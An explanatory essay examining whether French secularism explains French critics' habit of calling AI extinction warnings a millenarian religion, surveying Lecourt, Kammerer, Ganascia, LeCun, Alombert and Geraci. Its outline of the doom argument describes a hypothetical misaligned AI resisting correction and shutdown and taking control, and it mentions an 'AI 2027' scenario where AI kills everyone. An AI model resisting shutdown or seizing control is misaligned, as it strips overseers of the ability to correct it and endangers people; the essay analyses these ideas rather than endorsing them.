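# Secularism and the reading of AI doom as millenarian religion in France

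## What is being claimed about laïcité and AI doom?

AI doom is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence could kill humanity or permanently disempower it. Many French scientists, philosophers and journalists who reject the claim describe it as a religion, calling it a prophecy, an end-of-the-world cult, or a gnosis (a secret knowledge that saves those who hold it). Writers in other countries make the same comparison, but in France an obvious candidate for an explanation is laïcité, the country's much-disputed principle about religion in public life. The suggestion is that people who grow up with laïcité are quick to spot religion in unexpected places and to distrust it.

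Whether that is right depends partly on what laïcité means, and the French don't agree about that.

### The law and the culture

For most of the nineteenth century, the French state paid the clergy of a few recognised faiths and supervised them closely in return. The law of 9 December 1905 ended this arrangement. Its core is its first two articles, available in Legifrance's official text, *Loi du 9 décembre 1905* (1905). Under Article 1, the Republic ensures freedom of conscience and guarantees free worship, within the limits of public order. Under Article 2, it does not recognise, pay or subsidise any religion.

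The word laïcité appears nowhere in that law. It entered the Constitution only in 1946, as an adjective. Under Article 1 of the 1958 Constitution, which the Assemblée nationale publishes, France is "an indivisible, secular, democratic and social Republic" that respects all beliefs. Neither the law nor the Constitution defines laïcité, so the Conseil constitutionnel, the constitutional court, had to. Éduscol's *Thématique : « La laïcité »*, a teaching file by the court's staff, collects the rulings. In 2004 the court held that nobody may use religious belief to escape the common rules governing dealings between public bodies and private persons. In 2013 it held that laïcité requires the state to be neutral, to treat citizens of every religion equally and not to pay clergy. In the same ruling it let the state go on paying clergy in Alsace and Moselle, which belonged to Germany in 1905 and never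 came under the separation law.

The duty of neutrality applies to the state, local authorities and public services, but not to the people who use them, according to a government information sheet, info.gouv.fr's *Qu'est ce que la laïcité ?* (2019). The law's drafters did not set out to fight religion, and Parliament voted down the amendments that leaned that way, as the historian Jean Baubérot recounts in *Les sept laïcités françaises* (2016). In an interview for Brachet, Roder and colleagues' *Que vive la laïcité !* (2025), the historian Patrick Weil says the French state declared itself "not anti-religious, but areligious".

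It is hard to see how the legal rules of laïcité could change the way a person reads a forecast. The duty of neutrality does not apply to a philosopher who writes a newspaper column, and a neutral state has no official view on which doctrines are true. Public money still pays the clergy in Strasbourg but not in Lyon, yet columnists in the two cities presumably read predictions about AI in much the same way.

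The looser, cultural sense of laïcité is a better candidate. In *Un siècle de laïcité*, a study for the Conseil d'État (France's highest administrative court), Belliard, Herry-Marion and colleagues (2004) concede that laïcité has no single definition. They treat it as both a legal concept and a political philosophy, and say that in its broad sense it includes religion losing its hold over society. In *L'évolution de la laïcité en France*, Baubérot (2009) borrows the jurist Alessandro Ferrari's distinction between "juridical" laïcité (the rules) and "narrative" laïcité (the story people tell about them).

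The law on laïcité and the public understanding of it can differ for years. In 1989 three pupils at a school in Creil, outside Paris, refused to take off their headscarves in class. The Conseil d'État ruled that religious signs at school were compatible with laïcité so long as pupils did not wear them ostentatiously, but in the dominant public narrative headscarves and laïcité were incompatible. This mismatch lasted about fifteen years, until parliament banned conspicuous religious signs in state schools in 2004. More recently, in Droits & Libertés' *La loi de 1905 de sa genèse à son dévoiement actuel* (2026), Baubérot complained that neutrality had gone from a means to an end, so that the word increasingly stood for neutralising religion and confining it to an "intimate sphere".

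Others embrace the cultural sense. Nathalie Wolff, a public lawyer writing in the volume by Brachet and colleagues, presents laïcité as a French cultural worldview rooted in the eighteenth-century Encyclopedists' wish to examine everything using reason. In the same volume, the philosopher Catherine Kintzler argues that no authority can order a pupil to believe something, even if it is true, because a pupil who accepts a proposition on someone else's word has no autonomy. This standard applies directly to forecasts. Few readers can check an argument about future AI for themselves. If they share Kintzler's ideal and hear only that eminent people foresee catastrophe, they have good reason to ask how those people reached that conclusion.

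Some of this attitude is much older than 1905. Comparing several countries, Baubérot points out that Catholicism had a religious monopoly in France after Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in 1685. English and German Enlightenment thinkers tried to reform religion from within, while Voltaire and other French thinkers denounced its fanaticism. "Secular-rationalist culture" is a convenient name for this wider habit of treating reason and science as opponents of religious belief.

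It is easy to overstate how much France's secular reputation explains. The historian Jacqueline Lalouette (2008), in *Laïcité, anticléricalismes et antichristianisme*, notes that people often present laïcité and anticlericalism as French characteristics. In a 2008 survey of 959 people for the Catholic newspaper La Croix, which Baubérot reports, 79% thought that religions could help to pass on positive values to the young. Yet 77% thought that religion was a private matter and that religious authorities should not take public positions on the great questions of society. These answers seem to reflect a wish to keep religion out of public argument more than contempt for it.

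### Eschatology and millenarianism

Eschatology is teaching about the end of the world and what follows it. Millenarianism is the belief in an imminent, total and collective transformation of the world, usually through a catastrophe that gives way to a perfected age. The name comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation.

The historian Norman Cohn's definition of millenarianism, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *New Religious Movements*, also required supernatural help, but later scholars relaxed that condition. *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021), from CenSAMM, a research centre on such movements, cites an influential definition that covers secular cases, including groups who expect extraterrestrials to intervene. A critic can therefore call AI doom millenarian without claiming that anyone believes in God.

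"Apocalyptic" is an even looser term. In popular usage, according to CenSAMM's *Apocalypticism* (2021), it refers to belief in the likely or impending destruction of the world. By that definition, AI doom is apocalyptic, but so is a warning about an approaching asteroid. Calling either one apocalyptic is not evidence about whether the danger is real.

### The AI doom argument in outline

The argument has three steps. First, companies may build AI systems more capable than people at the things that give people power, such as science, planning and persuasion. Second, those systems may have goals that differ from ours, because developers shape a system's behaviour by training it, and good behaviour in training does not guarantee the right goals. Third, a capable system with the wrong goals has a reason to resist correction, since it cannot achieve its goals once someone has switched it off.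 If it resists successfully, people lose control, and they may die or become permanently powerless.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) survey the literature and find that "loss of control" typically refers to takeover by AI systems that are sufficiently capable and misaligned, meaning that their goals diverge from human ones. They also describe a version from Kulveit and colleagues with no sudden seizure of power, in which the economy, culture and the state gradually stop serving human preferences because the incentives to do so have weakened.

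In the same survey, Chin and colleagues argue that writers who discuss loss of control at length often fail to establish what control is. They propose that control means being able to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose some control to AI that is far below superhuman level.

Sceptics can also raise objections that don't depend on any opinion about religion. Such capable systems may be a long way off, training may work better than pessimists fear, or people might notice the trouble in time.

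### Three targets that French texts often merge

The warning of extinction usually appears alongside two other ideas, the singularity and transhumanism. The singularity is a predicted point at which machines improve themselves so fast that human history changes in ways no one can forecast, and its enthusiasts expect abundance afterward. Transhumanism is the movement to overcome human limits, including death, through technology. French texts often attack all three at once, as though an objection to any one of them applied to the others.

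There is some excuse for conflating AI optimists with "doomers". Ruby Thelot, in an essay for the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, observes that both expect the singularity but disagree about whether it will end well. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in CDAMM, a critical dictionary of apocalyptic movements, applies the specialist term "technological millenarianism" both to the belief that technology will bring a golden age and to the belief that it will destroy the human race.

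The promise and the fear also appear in the same workplaces. Stef Aupers, a cultural sociologist at Leuven, spent four months in Silicon Valley about twenty-five years ago and held about forty in-depth interviews, which he describes in the Social Science Research Council's *The future of the religious past*. One programmer, who went by the name "Reason", told him that everybody who wanted to become a god would become one. But Aupers also heard programmers talk of a "Frankenstein fear" because their software was a black box that behaved unpredictably and seemed to have a spirit of its own. Reason's prediction is a hope of salvation, whereas the fear is at least partly a report about how complex software behaves, which can be accurate even when the programmer talks about spirits.

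The ideas are also logically independent. Someone can want medicine to abolish ageing without expecting a singularity. Someone who finds transhumanism distasteful and thinks uploading a mind to a computer is nonsense can still worry that a powerful AI system would escape human control. Showing that the promise of immortality is wishful thinking does not weaken the three steps of the doom argument, because none of them contains that promise. When a French text compares "AI prophecies" to religion, readers therefore need to check which prophecy its author means.

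### The hypothesis as a chain

The idea that laïcité explains French dismissal of AI doom breaks down into three links:

1. Secular culture makes religious form easy to notice.
2. Noticing religious form in a belief lowers people's credence in it, meaning the probability they assign to its being true.
3. Lower credence produces dismissal, the judgement that AI doom deserves no serious weight in belief or policy.

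If the first link holds, French writers should make the comparison more often than writers elsewhere who discuss the same forecasts, and within France secular writers should make it more often than religious ones. The United States is a useful contrast because it also separates church and state but, as Baubérot explains, has a civil religion that openly invokes God. Comparing the two countries varies the culture while holding legal separation roughly constant, though they differ in many other ways, including how many of the big AI companies are based there. If the link is false, the comparison should be about as common among Americans and French Catholics as among secular French writers. Catholics might even make it more often, since they are familiar with eschatology.

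The second link concerns how individual readers think, which counts of newspaper articles can't show. A clean test would be an experiment in which two groups read the same argument for AI doom, one group also reads a passage on the argument's likeness to religious prophecy, and everyone estimates the probability of doom. If the link holds, the group with the extra passage will give lower estimates, and the drop will be larger among readers immersed in secular culture. If it fails, readers will accept the likeness without lowering their estimates. However, talk of prophecy may also remind readers of a genuine fault in a forecast, such as a deadline that keeps moving. They would then lower their estimates because of that fault, not because the argument resembles religion.

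Thelot makes this inference in an essay for the Social Science Research Council, finding that the AI apocalypse resembles earlier ones and concluding that the warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy". This doesn't establish that the resemblance came first in Thelot's own thinking. The essay also isn't French, so a writer can evidently make the inference without laïcité.

The third link, from lower credence to dismissal, holds only if credence drops close to zero or the reader rounds small probabilities down to nothing. Suppose a reader's probability of human extinction from AI falls from 10% to 5%. With roughly eight billion people alive, 5% still means 400 million expected deaths, which would be strange to ignore. If the link holds, support for precautions should rise and fall with people's probabilities. If it fails, some people who consider AI doom very unlikely will still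 back precautions, while others who consider it quite likely will want nothing done, perhaps because they think nobody can stop it.

Laïcité may also affect how people respond to AI doom regardless of whether they believe it. As mentioned earlier, 77% thought religion was private and wanted religious authorities to stay out of the great public questions. Someone with that attitude who sees AI doom as religion may want to keep it out of policy without deciding whether it is true. A sign of this would be a critic who objects to the standing of the people giving the warning but says little about probabilities.

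### The rival account

On the rival account, critics reject AI doom for reasons unrelated to religion and then use the religious analogy to express that rejection. They may think today's systems are too limited, or that the warnings look like advertising for the companies that build them. Some of their reasons are political. Bareis and Ackerl, for example, object that the narrative of catastrophic AI is already shaping policy decisions and creating political lock-in, a complaint that requires no theory of religion. In France, "religion" is a handy word for a belief that educated people should have outgrown. Laïcité would therefore explain why critics call AI doom a religion, but not why they reject it.

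If the rival account is right, a critic's article should still make a complete case without the religious analogy, and critics outside France should be just as dismissive in other words, such as "hype" or "science fiction". French critics who change their minds should do so because of technical or political developments, and then drop the religious language. If the chain is right, some critics should have little argument left without the analogy, and a good argument that resemblance proves nothing should sway them.

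Both accounts can be true of different people. A physicist may reject AI doom on technical grounds and call it a cult because the word is readily available. A reader with no technical opinion may then drop the idea because a physicist called it a cult. The analogy would result from the physicist's rejection but cause the reader's. A study of published articles would miss this effect on readers, because articles mostly record the views of the people who write them.

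## What do French critics say when they call AI doom a religion?

French writers were calling predictions about technology religious roughly twenty years before ChatGPT. Dominique Lecourt, a philosopher and historian of science, did so in 2003, when people feared cloning and nanotechnology. Others later used the same vocabulary for the singularity, and then for the claim that AI could kill everyone.

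French critics mean different things when they call AI doom a religion. Some mean that the belief is false. Others mean that technology companies use it as a sales pitch, or that it is a political ideology that hides who holds power. Only the first claim contradicts the argument for AI doom, and few of the critics conclude that AI is safe.

### Paradise, hell and cloning

In *Humain, posthumain*, Lecourt described a quarrel between techno-prophets, who expect technology to free people from human limits, and catastrophists, who expect it to ruin them. The literary scholar Hervé-Pierre Lambert (2009), in *La version française de l'imaginaire posthumain*, summarises Lecourt's thesis that both camps draw on one religious source, which gave technology a saving and millenarian mission. In this account, the techno-prophets are Americans, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the novelist Vernor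 Vinge, who popularised the singularity, and the catastrophists are Europeans, above all the German philosophers Hans Jonas and Jürgen Habermas.

In *Le catastrophisme ambiant nous empêche de préparer l'avenir*, Lecourt (2011) restated the argument for the Protestant weekly Réforme two months after the Fukushima nuclear accident. He starts from the Christian idea that time runs in one direction, where other civilisations saw cycles. Enlightenment thinkers secularised the idea and called it progress, and belief in progress held until after Hiroshima. Under the old scientism, people were to worship their own reason. Catastrophists, in Lecourt's view, credit science with the same unlimited power but expect it to do harm instead of good. He calls scientism and catastrophism variants of a single mythology, with an eschatological vision of "Paradis ou Enfer" (paradise or hell).

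Changing the sign makes a large difference. If one doctor expects a drug to cure a patient and another expects it to kill them, both believe the drug is powerful, but the patient needs to know which of them is right. Lecourt also describes as metaphysical the thesis that science has given humanity the means to annihilate itself. It looks more empirical, since whether a nuclear war could kill everybody depends on things like the number of warheads and how much soot would block the sun.

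His practical conclusion is milder than his language. He says that nobody can prove a risk is absent, but that people who become aware of a potential risk should find out whether it is real and look for a way around it. He objects to demanding certainty before acting because he thinks this would produce a timid "homme précautionneux" (precautionary man) who gives up on progress. Someone could accept everything he says about paradise and hell and still fund research into whether AI systems might escape control.

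By 2019 Lecourt himself sounded more worried. In his foreword to *L'avenir du transhumanisme*, a booklet by the philosopher Olivier Rey (2019), he attributed transhumanism to absolute "scientisme". But he also asked what would become of human rights when some people were already working on replacing us with conscious AI, and added that this was not science fiction.

Lambert doubted that the world divided as neatly as Lecourt suggested. In 1999 Peter Sloterdijk had caused an uproar in Germany by taking posthuman ideas seriously, and two European transhumanists, Nick Bostrom and David Pearce, had won support from institutions such as Oxford. Bostrom also does not fit Lecourt's scheme because he belongs to both camps. As Rey points out, Bostrom's long-run scenarios come down to extinction or posthumanity.

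France had its own catastrophists. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy published *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* ("For an enlightened catastrophism") in 2002. Jean-Michel Truong, a novelist and AI specialist, predicted that artificial intelligence would succeed humanity. Lambert calls Truong the "sombre prophète" of that moment, but he is describing Truong's books without trying to refute them. "Prophet" here just means someone who predicts the end of the human era. A count of religious words in French texts would therefore include some uses that aren't dismissive.

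### Prophecy as something to interpret

In *Singularité technologique, Singularité théologique* (2013), François Kammerer, then a philosopher at the University of Paris IV, observes that most philosophical discussion of the singularity, especially in French, had been "higher-order". Writers treated talk of the singularity as a kind of prophetic discourse ("discours prophétique"). They read it for symptoms and commented on it from a distance, but did very little to assess the forecasts. Kammerer contrasts this with a long 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, who asked whether a singularity would happen and what it would do to us.

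Kammerer's evidence for this habit is thin. He didn't survey the literature, and his footnotes on the French debate cite Lecourt, Jean-Michel Besnier's *Demain les posthumains* and one journal article. He also thought the reluctance was European and not especially French. His example is Habermas, who dismissed ideas about superior robot intelligence as adolescent speculation. Habermas is German, and the German state collects taxes on behalf of churches, so laïcité doesn't explain his dismissal.

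Kammerer then took the opposite approach to the one he had described, arguing that an atheist materialist, someone who thinks there is no God and only the material universe exists, should take seriously the idea that a godlike being will be created. He calls this event a theogony, the birth of a god.

The argument begins with three premises from Chalmers: people will one day build a machine as intelligent as they are; if they do, a machine more intelligent than any human will follow; and if that happens, there will eventually be one as far above humans as humans are above mice. Such a machine would know a great deal and be very powerful, and it could last almost indefinitely because its parts could be repaired. Kammerer thinks this already covers much of what people mean by a god.

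A god should also offer salvation, which is harder to argue for. Chalmers lists four possible fates for humanity after a singularity: extinction, isolation from the machines, inferiority to them, or integration with them. Kammerer supposes integration, in which people upload their minds to computers and join the superintelligence. He has to assume that an upload would be conscious and that it would be the same person as the original. He admits that the second assumption is harder to defend. If someone copied your mind while you were still alive, the copy would seem to be somebody else. But if a surgeon replaced your neurons one at a time with working electronic parts, it is hard to say when you would stop being you.

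A superintelligence might then resurrect the dead by simulating the universe backwards to recover information about the past, and using that information to rebuild their minds. It would have a motive if the people who had merged with it still missed their husbands, wives and parents. The revived would want their own parents back, and so on through the generations. One objection is that merging with a superintelligence might change what people want. Kammerer replies that reviving the dead could be a low priority and still happen, because by then it would take few resources and the delay wouldn't matter to the dead.

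His account also includes a last judgement, in which the revived might refuse to bring back Hitler or Stalin, or might bring them back on worse terms, in a technological equivalent of hell. Because the superintelligence's computing power would be finite, access to its thoughts would be scarce, and some people would enjoy more of this secular beatitude than others. He advises spreading humanist values and building an equal society, so that those who merge first will want to bring everyone else back. For an individual, it might help to be well liked and to have many descendants.

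Kammerer claims only that the probability of all this is not negligible, and he concedes that readers may find it hard to accept all his assumptions at once. Suppose there are five: superintelligence arrives, it merges with us, uploads preserve the person, the past can be recovered, and the merged beings still want their dead back. If each has a 50% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 3%.

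Kammerer's paper bears on the second link in the laïcité hypothesis, that noticing religious form in a belief makes people find it less credible. He sees more religious form in the singularity than any of its critics do, including a last judgement, and he doesn't treat it as a reason for doubt. He points out that the singularity fits materialism, which holds that intelligence depends only on physical organisation. Someone who believes in immaterial souls can object that no machine could have what makes a human mind work, but a strict atheist can't. Secular philosophy can therefore make AI forecasts easier to believe. Kammerer is only one philosopher, though, and he presents himself as an exception.

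Kammerer says almost nothing about extinction. He accepts it as one of Chalmers's four plausible outcomes, then sets it aside to discuss a happier one. Yet extinction needs fewer assumptions than resurrection, since nobody has to upload a mind or reconstruct the past. If Kammerer's heaven deserves serious thought, the possibility that AI kills us probably does too.

### AI doom as a false belief

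In 2017, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's *Le mythe de la singularité* brought the same religious language to general readers. Ganascia is a computer scientist who also trained in philosophy, and he chaired the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation. The publisher's summary applies the label "ce nouveau millénarisme" (this new millenarianism) to both the threat to humanity from machines and the promise of "transhumanity", with its hope of immortality. It names Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates among the people who worry about the prospect.

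Ganascia explained his reasons in the La Réserve Magazine interview *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?* He says machines have only the intelligence people give them. He doesn't believe they will suddenly seize power, and he calls the idea an "ancestral myth of the creature turning against the creator". He doesn't believe in technological determinism either, and he says people are free and will always keep power over decisions.

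The first two reasons are at least about machines. The third is weaker than it sounds, because if the future is open, people are also free to hand over control that they can't get back, which is the possibility the AI doom argument is about. Ganascia himself accepts that people could use their freedom to create "terrifying societies". He worries about facial recognition, about brain implants whose owner could add or erase memories, and about digital technology giving power to forces that, unlike democratic states, are accountable to nobody.

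At least one reader took the religious comparison further. In the blog review *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers*, Ben-Ari (2017) was struck by Ganascia's parallel with monotheistic religions and their belief in a better world. He called AI a modern version of those religions, with pseudo-scientists as its apostles. This may be an example of the comparison's effect on readers, which is hard to see in published articles. But Ben-Ari also had his own objection, that predictions of longer lives ignored war, famine and global warming, so the comparison may not have changed his view. The comparison also concerned the promise of a better world and had little to do with doom.

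Kammerer's complaint about the lack of direct assessment still applied. A reviewer for La Vie des idées (2018) grouped Ganascia's book with other rebuttals, more or less indignant or ironic, and found little properly philosophical analysis of transhumanism. Philosophers who did attempt such an analysis, such as Besnier, were very critical and saw transhumanism as a revival of gnostic dualism. Critics often apply the gnostic label but rarely explain it, according to *Is transhumanism a form of gnosis?*.

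Calling AI doom a "cult" is harsher than calling it a "myth", because "cult" describes the believers as well as the belief. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* reports that two French-born AI researchers, Yann LeCun and François Chollet, used the word. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, spoke of "apocalyptic cults". Chollet, then at Google, said that "AI doomers" and "singularitarians" were similarly formed eschatological cults, and that they drive normal people to crazy beliefs and behaviour.

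They were reacting to screenshots from the chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of advanced AI. Members described months of grief, and one had trouble sleeping and eating. Chollet said he sometimes heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement, some because they expected AI to kill them within 10 to 20 years and others because they expected to be living in an Eden of abundance by then.

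These anecdotes are good evidence that some people are suffering, but they are little help in judging whether the forecast is true, since people also lose sleep over accurate cancer diagnoses. The screenshots were also a selection. Even so, one of the members quoted reminded the others that they had only expert opinion and that experts are wrong all the time, and people in cults don't usually talk that way.

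LeCun said that nobody should dismiss a risk just because it causes fear. He complained that the prophecies made people feel helpless when they could have been looking for technical solutions, and that a small number of radicals with "wealthy-yet-terrified donors" had too much influence on policymakers. Chollet argued on technical grounds that there was no need to worry about a machine takeover, because current AI lacked intelligence and generality.

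Neither man is straightforward evidence about French culture. Both built their careers largely in the United States, and here they were writing in English for an international audience. Chollet's example of a sensible precaution was the 401k, an American pension plan. They may have brought a suspicion of religion from France, or picked up the word "cult" in Silicon Valley, where it was already in use.

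### AI doom as a sales pitch

Two public warnings about AI in 2023 gave French critics a new target. In March an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May a one-sentence statement placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, companies that sell AI.

The journalist Thibault Prévost's book *Les prophètes de l'IA* (2024) has a subtitle that translates as "Why Silicon Valley is selling us the apocalypse". The publisher's summary describes the technology oligarchs as "child kings" who are "playing messiah" to spread shock and awe and to keep control of their tool. The religious terms describe the sellers, who appear as prophets and messiahs preaching extinction. According to the summary, AI can't end the world, but it does endanger society and people's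 freedoms.

Even if companies profit from warning of an AI catastrophe, that doesn't show the warning is false. Locksmiths profit from the fear of burglary, and burglaries do happen. To show that AI cannot cause a catastrophe, a critic has to address what AI systems can do or how well people can control them.

The marketing theory also fits some warnings better than others. A company that describes its product as powerful enough to end the world is advertising that power, but a call for a moratorium is harder to explain as marketing. The publisher's summary attributes that call to the software's developers, but the heads of the three companies did not sign the March letter. Elon Musk did, and he founded a rival AI company that same year, so it is easy to suspect him of a commercial motive. Such a motive is harder to find for the academics who signed.

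It is also hard to accuse AI doom of being both a sales pitch and a cult. A cult needs sincere believers, like the terrified donors LeCun describes, while someone playing messiah is putting on an act. Both descriptions could still be right about different people, with cynical executives frightening a sincere public. But a critic who says this has to say who belongs in which group, and can't use the executives' cynicism as evidence against researchers who warned of the same danger and had nothing to sell.

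### AI doom as a political ideology

In her 2025 essay *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, published in La Vie des idées, the philosopher Anne Alombert describes transhumanism as the main ideology of Silicon Valley and says it serves the digital giants. She calls the expectation of an imminent superintelligence a "mythologie" and sees it also in the March 2023 open letter, which warned of digital minds that might threaten humanity's future.

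Alombert takes the idea of a technological myth from two earlier French philosophers. In 1958 Gilbert Simondon criticised the "mythical representation of the robot", in which people imagine machines as their doubles and credit them with a soul and a separate existence. In 1980 Georges Canguilhem complained that phrases such as "artificial brain" had begun as useful scientific models and ended up as propaganda. He thought this propaganda served to hide the people making decisions behind the anonymity of the machine. On this view, when a company replaces its staff with software, saying "AI is taking our jobs" conveniently leaves out the managers who decided to do it.

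Alombert says neither philosopher was denying the risks of digital technology. She takes them to be suggesting that people have posed the problem badly. She thinks we face an industrial revolution in mental work, not the arrival of an algorithmic consciousness. She draws on Plato's story of the invention of writing, in which an Egyptian king objects that people who rely on written texts will stop using their memories. She fears that people who let ChatGPT write for them may likewise lose the ability to express themselves. She also fears that culture may grow more uniform as models learn from text that other models produced, and that propagandists will be able to mass-produce falsehoods. She blames the companies' business models more than the technology, and cites Wikipedia as an example of a better way to organise it.

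These worries are serious, and they don't depend on a view about superintelligence. But the essay doesn't refute the extinction warning. The argument for AI doom doesn't require a conscious machine. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without being aware of the board, and a system that resisted being switched off would be just as hard to stop if it felt nothing. Canguilhem's point about hidden decision-makers is also compatible with the warning, since the people who could build a dangerous system are decision-makers too.

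Alombert has continued in this direction with *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026), a three-way conversation about the psychological, social and anthropological changes that AI brings, based on the premise that there is more to discuss than risks and opportunities. In *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, the essayist Gabriel Azaïs also worries about what the extinction story displaces. "A myth sweeps everything aside," Azaïs writes, arguing that the tale of the machine that turns on its maker discourages a more rational critique of technology, which would see a risk that AI enslaves people or makes them redundant.

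One could test this complaint about distraction by checking whether newspapers and parliaments gave less attention to jobs or surveillance after the extinction warnings of 2023. Neither essay includes such a test. The warnings may instead have drawn more attention to AI in general, including to these other worries.

At VivaTech, the Paris technology fair, in 2026, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open-source AI effectively illegal, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He compared such restrictions to the Catholic Church's and the Ottoman Empire's attempts to resist the printing press, which went on to bring mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism. He called anyone who would block large language models as dangerous "a medieval obscurantist". The phrase "safety priesthood" in the headline is the journal's, not his.

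LeCun's comparison with apocalyptic cults treated the people warning about AI as frightened believers, but here the safety-minded companies are bishops who want to decide what everyone else may read. He sees "a big arrogance and superiority complex" in the idea that only a few can be trusted to control AI. He is objecting to restrictions on open models, and someone could agree with him about those while still believing that AI might kill us all.

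This comparison sounds the most like the French quarrel between Church and Enlightenment, whose vocabulary had already appeared in French debates about technology. In his 2011 article, Lecourt recalls the Heidelberg Appeal of 1992, in which scientists, including dozens of Nobel laureates, denounced critics of technology as followers of an obscurantist ideology. Opponents of technology use anticlerical language too. Pièces et main d'œuvre, a group hostile to technology, took the title of *Écrasons l'infâme* from Voltaire's slogan against the Church, and it complains that the Catholic University of Lille was too open-minded about transhumanism.

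LeCun's comparison depends on his claim that language models spread knowledge, as printed books do, and don't generate it. If so, restricting them does look like censorship. But companies also run these models as agents that write and execute code, which books can't do. He also thinks that language models offer no path to human-level intelligence, which would make the restrictions pointless as well as illiberal. The history of printing can't settle that technical claim.

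Alombert and LeCun both say the warnings serve a few powerful companies, and both want AI to be more open. They disagree about the technology. LeCun compares AI to the printing press and expects another Enlightenment, while Alombert draws on Plato, who called writing a *pharmakon*, Greek for both remedy and poison. But LeCun also told the VivaTech audience that culture and democracy would be "in big trouble" if everyone got their information from the same few AI assistants.

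## How closely does AI doom resemble millenarian belief?

The publisher of Ganascia's book applied the label "new millenarianism" to both the promise of immortality and the threat from machines. The label fits the promise much better. Scholars of religion have compared AI forecasts with ancient apocalyptic writing in some detail, but mostly forecasts by people who look forward to the singularity.

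### Alienation, a heavenly world and new bodies

Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, gave the comparison its name in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He lists three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of humans so that they can live there in purified bodies. He argues that popular science books about robotics and AI contain all three and lend them the authority of science.

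*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) compares religious texts such as the Book of Revelation with the predictions of Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In the religious texts, good people suffer because evil is winning. God will soon defeat it and found a purified kingdom, and because sin taints human beings, they will need angelic bodies to live there. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the problem is the limits of the body. People learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. The two men predict that technology will soon produce a virtual world where superintelligent machines live alongside human minds that have been copied into software and will live forever. Simulation will even bring back the dead. Technological progress takes over God's role, and both men think the outcome is inevitable.

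The match isn't perfect even here. The engineer Kevin Warwick, whom Geraci puts in the same group, expects people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies. Most robotics research doesn't depend on these promises. When Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed the promises.

Geraci also thinks Western apocalyptic religion caused these beliefs, which is a stronger claim than saying they look alike. He contrasts the West with Japan, where, in Shinto, manufactured objects can have spiritual power, as rivers and trees do. In the early days of industrial robotics, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when robots arrived at a factory. In that setting, robots can join the present world without anyone needing to leave it. The contrast is suggestive, but two cultures are a small sample,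 and Geraci says the Japanese case needs considerably more data.

Applying the three elements to extinction warnings gives a very different result. Alienation is one example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American who has warned about AI for about two decades, wrote in Time in 2023 that if development goes ahead everyone will die, "including children who did not choose this". *Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) quotes this passage. He is appealing to people who want the present world to continue. The PauseAI members who described months of grief also seem attached to this world, since people don't usually grieve over losing something they wanted to escape.

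There is no heaven in AI doom either. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in 2025, has one ending in which AI kills everybody by mid-2030 to make room for more solar panels and data centres, as the Irish Examiner reports in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In that ending, nobody survives to receive a purified body or live in the new world.

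AI doom also lacks the perfected age found in definitions of millenarianism. In the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology, the term covers expectations of imminent radical betterment on Earth, and Hughes (2008), who directed a transhumanist institute, adds a redeemer who will cast down the evil and raise up the righteous. Extinction warnings predict destruction without a redeemer, a reward for the righteous or a better age. The gradual version of AI doom, in which institutions slowly stop serving human preferences, also lacks a single final day.

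A critic could reply that people who fear AI often imagine a heaven too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2022 that AI would help us colonise space, cure all diseases and "build new realities". In May 2023 he signed the statement on the risk of extinction. His outlook as a whole does resemble the old pattern of doom and salvation.

In Revelation the plagues come before God's kingdom and clear the way for it, so a believer can welcome them. But for Altman, the catastrophe would prevent the paradise. Plenty of people could also fear the catastrophe without hoping for the paradise.

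### Imminence, totality and the elect

Other common features of millenarian movements don't require a heaven, and extinction warnings match these better.

AI doom resembles millenarian belief most obviously in expecting the end soon. In 2024 Yudkowsky told the Guardian that humanity's remaining time looked "more like five years than 50 years", and added that it could be two or ten. Two years have passed, but that doesn't refute him because he gave a range. The Millerites, an American movement, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and were proved wrong when the day passed. When the evidence is uncertain, giving a range or a probability is more honest than naming a day, but it also makes the forecast harder to refute. People can check a weather forecaster's probabilities against hundreds of days, but they can't check a probability of human extinction that way because extinction can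 happen only once.

Warnings about AI are also total. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari has written that if we mishandle AI, it might extinguish "the light of consciousness itself". Lagerkvist and her co-authors compare this to a passage in Jeremiah in which the prophet sees the earth in chaos and the heavens without light. The images are similar, but Jeremiah's desolation comes from God's anger, while Harari's would come from people losing control of something they had built.

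The AI extinction scenario leaves no survivors, while many religious apocalypses spare part of humanity. The Bayside movement in New York formed around Veronica Lueken, who passed on messages from the Virgin Mary. As Wojcik (2011) recounts in *Avertive Apocalypticism*, its prophecies said that a comet called the "Ball of Redemption", a third world war and other disasters would together kill three-quarters of mankind. At today's population, that would leave about two billion people alive.

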